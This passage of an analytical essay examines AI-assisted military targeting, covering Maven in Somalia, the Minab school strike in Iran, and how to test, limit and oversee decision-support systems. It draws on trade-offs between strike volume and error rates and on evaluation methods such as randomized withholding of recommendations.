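The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is Namir Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, which Airwars and the Intercept jointly published in November 2026. Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia in December 2017. The figures below are the Intercept's, as given in *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article.

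| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

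The change in risk per strike is also less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap this large between the two periods would appear by chance about one time in four.

A change in policy could explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) describes a report in which Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as the killing of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, before Maven reached the country. Africa Command disputed one account of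 the new standards but declined to give its own for security reasons.

Iraq offers a rough comparison. A rule change in December 2016 let more ground commanders there call in strikes, and Khan and Gopal write that this may have contributed to a sharp increase in civilian deaths. The battle for western Mosul, which intensified in 2017, is another possible cause. Maven did not reach Iraq until a year after the rule change, so AI was not necessary for such an increase.

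Nobody outside the military can separate these explanations, because the list of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*. The Intercept article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Maven may have played little part in the earliest strikes, since the troops in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. It is also unclear who carried out some of the attacks. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that Airwars' broad criteria help expose covert American strikes but can also lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States.

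The figures contradict the claim that civilian harm in Somalia fell after Maven arrived. Maven may have made individual strikes somewhat safer while looser rules made them more dangerous, or it may have made things worse. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told the journalists that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Supporting that claim would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and only the military has the data.

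### The war in Iran and the school at Minab

AI's role in the American campaign against Iran is better documented, at least for the pace of attacks. The Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

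The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump blamed Iran. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed those involved in the strike, but it had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report on the delays. Information about the causes therefore comes mostly from officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg in September. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives their account in some detail.

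| What went wrong, according to the officials | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, but images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch | Outdated data |
| An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database | Poor record-keeping |
| Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Excessive reliance on software |

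Bloomberg also blames staffing cuts, and Erfan mentions a "gutted civilian-protection office". The newsletter's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes further than the findings it describes, which do not include a recognition model mistaking the school for a barracks. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the reported failures all occurred before launch, in the choice of target, and the same records could have led to a strike on the school with an ordinary bomb.

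The strike resembles the attack on the Razzo family in Mosul more than it resembles a failure of image recognition. In both cases, the attackers acted on outdated intelligence about a military site, and their checks did not catch the error. The Mosul attack happened two years before Maven existed, so this kind of error does not require AI.

AI may still have made the error harder to catch. The staff apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound, which is reasonable only if the software looks for outdated data and usually finds it. This kind of deference differs from what the experiments on automation bias tested, because Maven gave no wrong advice to follow. Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, each side thought that checking the data was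 the other's job.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI this way could be a good remedy if the software has access to recent satellite images and to records such as the 2019 note.

Minab alone is not enough to estimate how often strikes in the campaign went wrong. One known error among more than 1,000 targets would be a rate of 0.1 per cent, but investigators have not examined the other targets as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq, where they found that the official rate was much too low. There is also no comparable opening day without AI, because no earlier American targeting staff had worked at that pace.

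### Fewer errors per strike but more strikes

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistaken strikes. Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes a month, of which 10 per cent hit the wrong target. If an algorithm halves the error rate to 5 per cent but finds targets so quickly that the force carries out 500 strikes a month, mistaken strikes rise from 10 to 25. At the lower error rate, mistaken strikes fall only if the force carries out fewer than 200 strikes a month.

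In Somalia, strikes increased about 2.4 times. To keep civilian deaths at 25, the later strikes would have needed to kill an average of 0.16 civilians each instead of 0.39. Even if Maven had halved the risk per strike, total civilian deaths would have risen.

Whether the algorithm caused the 15 additional wrongful strikes in the example depends on what would have happened without it. If the force could have prepared only 100 strikes, the algorithm made the other 400 possible, and the people killed by mistake in those strikes would otherwise have lived. If the force would have carried out all 500 strikes anyway, at the old error rate, 50 would have been wrongful, and the algorithm prevented 25 of them. The reported tenfold increase in pace in Iran suggests that AI made many strikes possible, though a government determined to hit the same targets might have spread the strikes over several weeks.

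Lewis told Khan about a related effect. Armed forces acquire more precise weapons, he said, and then use them to "make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", such as strikes in city streets, rather than to reduce the danger to civilians. More accurate identification could have the same result if commanders respond by approving targets in more crowded places. Fewer strikes would then hit the wrong target, but each mistake could kill more people.

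A count of wrongful strikes also doesn't show how widely their death tolls vary. The strike on the school in Minab killed more people than the minimum combined death toll that Airwars recorded for all 153 strikes in the two years after Maven reached Somalia. When a few strikes cause most of the deaths, an algorithm could prevent many small errors and barely change the total, while a simple rule to recheck schools and hospitals might greatly reduce it.

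Defenders of algorithmic targeting can reply that the number of strikes is a matter of policy. Commanders can use a better algorithm to carry out the same 100 strikes with half the errors, or spend the time it saves on checking. Some evidence suggests that policy can protect civilians without weakening a campaign. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, partly by studying normal civilian activity before an attack. Lewis found that the changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission. This supports the defenders' point that technology does not determine total harm, but it also means that a government can't credit the algorithm with saving lives if its own policy puts them back at risk by allowing more strikes.

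Defenders of algorithmic targeting can also argue that more strikes may end a war sooner. In the example, the faster campaign hits 475 real targets a month instead of 90. If victory requires destroying a fixed number of real targets, the faster campaign would involve about half as many wrongful strikes before winning. But if the enemy replaces its losses or fights on despite them, that calculation fails, and the number of wrongful strikes depends more on how long the war lasts.

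Suppose each wrongful strike kills three civilians and the slower campaign would last a year. The slower campaign would then kill 360 civilians by mistake, and the faster one would kill fewer only if it ended the war in less than 4.8 months. If the rest of the fighting kills another 100 civilians a month, the faster campaign would save lives overall by ending the war within about nine months. The faster campaign has to shorten the war less when the rest of the fighting is deadlier.

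The argument therefore depends on whether the additional strikes shorten the war, and the record is mixed. ISIS eventually lost its territory to allied ground troops supported by heavy American bombing. In Somalia, the United States has carried out at least 104 strikes in 2026, compared with about 77 a year in Shabibi's later period, and its allies are still fighting al-Shabaab northwest of Mogadishu. The war there might have gone worse with fewer strikes, but the strikes have not ended it in the nine years since Maven arrived.

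## Deferring only within tested limits, and what the tests must measure

A commander can defer to the system only on narrow tasks, in conditions where testers have measured its errors, and return the decision to people in all other conditions.

Suppose an algorithm is right 95 per cent of the time in tested conditions and 60 per cent outside them, while officers are right 80 per cent of the time in both. The value of the policy then depends on how much of the war resembles the test.

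| Who decides | 90% of cases in tested conditions | 50% of cases in tested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, always | 80% right | 80% right |
| Algorithm, always | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Algorithm in tested conditions, officers elsewhere | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The 87.5 per cent in the bottom row depends on the staff noticing every case that falls outside the tested conditions. If they notice only half, it falls to 82.5 per cent, barely better than the officers alone. The policy therefore needs clear limits and a reliable way to tell when a case is outside them.

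### Drawing the limits

Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask three questions before relying on a decision support system.

- **Scope:** how clearly has someone defined what the system should and should not do?
- **Data:** does the training data support the system's conclusions?
- **Human-machine interaction:** how do operators understand the output, and what can they and the system do together in a given setting?

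Scope is easy to define for software that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given point. It is much harder to define for a language model sold as a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues expected operators to use such models for tasks that nobody had tested. Armed forces now use general-purpose models in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. A test of such a model on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on the next task an operator gives it.

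The data question is hardest to answer for the targets that matter most, because an enemy hides its rarest and most valuable equipment. As for interaction, even the wording of an output can affect how people use it. "There is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future. An officer who instead reads "Unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with these three indicators" can see where the number came from and is prompted to ask whether this case is like the others.

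These questions leave open how finely to divide the conditions. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) proposes a scheme. Meerveld and Lindelauf were among the writers who called it irresponsible for armed forces to ignore AI, and here they argue that responsible use depends on the setting. They combine five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war, to get 75 contexts. An underwater vehicle avoiding mines has noisy data and little time, so its operator needs a quick indication of how uncertain the software's output is. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision and can audit the calculation.

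*Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), the journal article that sets out the scheme in full, presents it as a way to turn general principles into practical guidelines. The scheme is useful for deciding which standards apply, but its contexts are too broad to serve as test limits. The Air Force program that failed when its images came from overhead could have stayed in the same domain, type of operation and phase of conflict. A limit that would have caught the failure has to specify the sensor and the angle, and probably the season, the terrain and the kinds of vehicle as well. Meerveld and Lindelauf also concede that real missions often fall into more than one of their categories.

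### Handing back control when confidence is low

Nobody can list every relevant condition in advance, so some designers use the system's own confidence to decide when a person should step in. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes a controller of this kind. It is meant for a large war with thousands of targets a day, in which analysts could not re-inspect every detection without creating a backlog.

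The controller takes two numbers for each target: the algorithm's confidence and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. It classes each number as low, moderate or high, and each of the nine possible combinations has a rule that sets the level of human involvement. The categories overlap, so a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. With those values, four rules apply with equal weight, and the controller averages their results.

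| Human involvement | What people check |
|---|---|
| Maximum | The output of every stage, from detection to the choice of weapon |
| Moderate | Any output whose confidence or risk estimate misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | Only the final decision to fire |

A person always makes the final decision. Lowrance and colleagues present a design, with no experiment to show how it performs.

Its main weakness is the confidence score. The last step of a typical image classifier turns raw scores into numbers that add up to 1 across the categories in its training data. If those categories are tanks, trucks and missile launchers, with none for "something else", the classifier has to divide its confidence among the three even when the picture shows a combine harvester. The Air Force program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time. The controller would have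 treated that as high confidence and given a commander with a high tolerance for risk the lightest checks while the program was failing.

Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images and say designers could add more inputs. One useful input would measure how far an image differs from the test images. Another would replace the reported confidence with the share of recent answers at that confidence level that proved right. If analysts had checked 20 of the overhead images, they would probably have found about five right answers, not the 18 that 90 per cent confidence implies.

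A different problem with the dial is that a risk tolerance of 33 has no defined meaning, so nobody can dispute it the way they could dispute a stated trade-off. For example, a commander who says that one wrongful strike is as bad as ten missed targets implies a threshold of 0.91.

Lowrance and colleagues justify lighter checks at the early stages partly by pointing to the final check. But the officer who makes the final decision may assume that somebody has already verified the earlier output.

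### Outcomes that nobody sees

Setting limits requires error rates, which are hard to measure when the decision determines what people can learn afterwards. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of New York judges who decided whether arrested people should go home or wait in jail for trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime before trial, which in the study mainly meant missing a court date, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. They had to solve two problems to make that estimate.

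The first was that they could see what released people did, but not what the jailed ones would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record shows which was right. If the officer refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

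In targeting, investigators rarely learn whether a vehicle that was not attacked was a real target. Suppose officers examine 1,000 vehicles and attack 100, and investigators later establish that 80 of those were real targets. Analysts then run an algorithm on the same 1,000 cases. It also recommends 100 attacks, of which 60 match the officers' choices, and 57 of those 60 were real targets. The officers did not attack the other 40, so nobody knows how many of them were real targets. The algorithm's precision could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent, so the records can't show whether it beats the officers' 80 per cent. This example also assumes a full investigation of every strike, which was far from the practice in Iraq and Syria.

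Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. The lenient judges released many people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the records of everyone they released showed how the algorithm would have done if it had chosen whom else to jail. An armed force could make the same comparison between teams that approve many strikes and teams that approve few. It could not ethically order extra strikes to fill in the data, but it could pick a random sample of the vehicles it left alone and keep watching them, or check them against later intelligence.

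### What random assignment can recover

A stronger method is to give officers the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gives the exact difference in error rates between people with and without the algorithm, even though neither group's full error rate is known.

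Random assignment gives both groups of cases the same number of real targets, apart from chance. Suppose officers with recommendations make 100 strikes, 90 of them on real targets, and officers without them make 100 strikes, 80 of them on real targets. The first group made ten fewer wrongful strikes. It also missed ten fewer real targets, because it started with the same number and hit ten more. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many targets escaped altogether. The method assumes that investigators examine strikes equally well in both groups and that a decision in one case doesn't affect another. The second assumption can fail in war, because a strike on one truck may send the rest into hiding.

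Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring formula based on age and criminal history recommended either release without a deposit or cash bail. In interim data on 1,891 cases, judges agreed with the recommendation about 76 per cent of the time when they saw it and 70 per cent when they did not. Their error rate did not change. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model, now an old one, also did worse than the judges.

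These results differ from those of the New York study and most of the research that followed Meehl. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they involved different algorithms, judges and places. They show why a commander needs a test of the specific system on the specific task, since "formulas beat experts" was true on average but would have been bad advice in Dane County.

### Aims the score leaves out

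The second problem for Kleinberg and colleagues, which they call omitted payoff bias, was that judges might care about things the algorithm ignored. A judge who released a slightly riskier defendant may have been trying to save the person's job, or may have worried more about violence than about missed court dates. That decision looks like a mistake if only missed court dates are counted. The researchers tested for this bias by checking other outcomes, and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

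An evaluator of targeting recommendations can do the same by scoring each decision on military value alone, on value with different penalties for civilian harm, and on value with a bridge or power station kept intact for later. If the algorithm outscores the officers on all of these objectives, it doesn't matter much which one the officers had in mind. If it outscores them on only some, the dispute is about aims, and the commander has to settle it before deciding whether to defer. This test covers only the objectives the evaluator thought to list. Interviewing officers about cases where they overrode the algorithm, before telling them the outcome, might reveal others.

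### A fair comparison

A test that could justify deference needs several features that the Air Force's published trials mostly lack.

| Feature | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| People alone, algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm | Nobody can tell whether human review removes errors or adds them |
| The same information and realistic time limits | The score partly measures who had better preparation |
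| Judges who don't know who or what produced each answer | Opinions about AI affect the marks |
| Wrongful strikes and missed targets counted separately | A single score hides which error the system makes |
| Scores under several stated objectives | One side may lose for pursuing a legitimate aim |
| Scenarios unlike the training data | The result holds only for conditions the developer chose |

Each of the three conditions needs different people or different cases, because an officer who has seen the recommendation for a case can't then decide that case without its influence. The algorithm is easier to test, since analysts can run it on old cases as often as they like.

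Rare errors require large tests. If officers wrongly strike 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and the algorithm 1 per cent, a test needs about 2,300 civilian vehicles in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. It needs more if each officer judges many vehicles, because one careless officer then affects many results. Simulations can include that many vehicles, but a three-day exercise with 20 problems cannot.

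An outside team should write the unfamiliar scenarios and keep them from the developers. The scenarios should also test the handover to an officer by measuring how often the system's confidence falls when conditions change, how often the crew notices, and how long the officer needs to understand the situation and take over. It is safer to defer to a system that fails in snow but warns the crew than to one that fails slightly less often without warning.

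Some of this testing could continue during a war by withholding recommendations at random. That would be hard to defend once commanders had good evidence that the recommendations save lives, but until then nobody knows which group of cases is getting the worse treatment.

### Decisions on which experts disagree

This design still needs a ground truth, and for some decisions there isn't one. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called In the Moment for such cases. Its launch statement, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), takes an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of a tumour lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the spread of outlines that experts drew. If the algorithm's outline falls within that spread, they treat it as comparable to a human's.

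The idea needs adapting for yes-or-no decisions. If six of ten commanders would approve a strike and four would refuse, both answers fall within the spread, so even a coin toss would pass the test. Over many cases, though, a coin would approve some strikes expected to kill ten civilians and refuse similar ones expected to kill two. A useful test must therefore measure whether choices reflect consistent priorities. DARPA planned to do this by measuring how experts weigh competing considerations and comparing an algorithm's choices with theirs.

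The programme studied battlefield medicine, not targeting. It measured attributes such as a medic's tendency to favour patients from the same unit, or to treat the victim of an attack before the attacker. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the developers, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects these attributes, and a formula picks the option closest to a particular person's profile. Medics reviewed the decisions of different decision-makers and chose which they would delegate to.

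McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. When they had to choose, they preferred an algorithm matched to a profile over an unmatched one 85 per cent of the time, the target Kitware gives for the second phase. But alignment correlated only weakly with trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" was AI. The March 2026 announcement from Dstl, the UK defence laboratory, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no results.

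These measures show whether people will delegate, but not whether more patients would live. A medic who unduly favours comrades may well trust software that does the same. In targeting, a commander with a high tolerance for civilian deaths could be very satisfied with a system that matches it perfectly. The method can show whose priorities a system follows, which is useful when a commander wants to delegate within stated intentions, but somebody else has to decide whether those priorities are acceptable.

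### Whether the limits would hold in war

Even well-designed limits can fail when commanders want more targets. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. "We didn't go through them one by one," one source said. The Israeli military disputes such accounts. Commanders can feel pressure to loosen limits because the limits slow targeting every day and the errors they prevent are mostly invisible.

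An enemy can add to the pressure. Suppose a system processes 1,000 possible targets a day and refers the 5 per cent that fall outside tested conditions to a staff that can properly examine 100 a day. If the enemy drapes nets over its vehicles and that share rises to 30 per cent, the staff receive 300 cases a day. They can leave 200 unexamined and unattacked, as the policy requires, or accept recommendations that no test supports. Decoys cause the opposite problem. A good inflatable tank looks like the tanks in the test images, so the system reports high confidence and does not refer it to the staff.

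Probasco and colleagues recommend treating permission to use a system like rules of engagement, which commanders tighten or loosen as circumstances change. Deployment should be reversible. They would also have units qualify their operators, recertify themselves often, appoint an AI safety officer and record incidents. But reversal requires people who can still do the work, and if 20 staff with Maven have replaced a cell of 2,000, only those 20 remain to do it when Maven is switched off. It would also help to give the power to widen the limits to someone who isn't responsible for producing targets.

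Meerveld and Lindelauf similarly propose a database of military AI failures, sorted by seriousness and context. It could show where limits need tightening, but it would have its own selective labels problem because it would contain only the errors that somebody discovered. A region may have no recorded incidents because no investigator has visited it.

### What military test rules require

American policy already includes the principle of tested limits. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for explicit, well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. That directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to software that only advises a headquarters.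 Neither document requires comparing a system's performance with that of people doing the same task unaided, which is the evidence a policy of deference needs most.

The Pentagon's ability to oversee its own policy is also in doubt. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's responsible AI work. Its review, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a January 2026 strategy that prioritises speed, and finds that the office in charge of responsible AI has problems with staffing and collaboration. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February. By then, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or one for every 126 uses. The armed services do much of the testing themselves,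 but three people could hardly check whether each system has stayed within its tested conditions.
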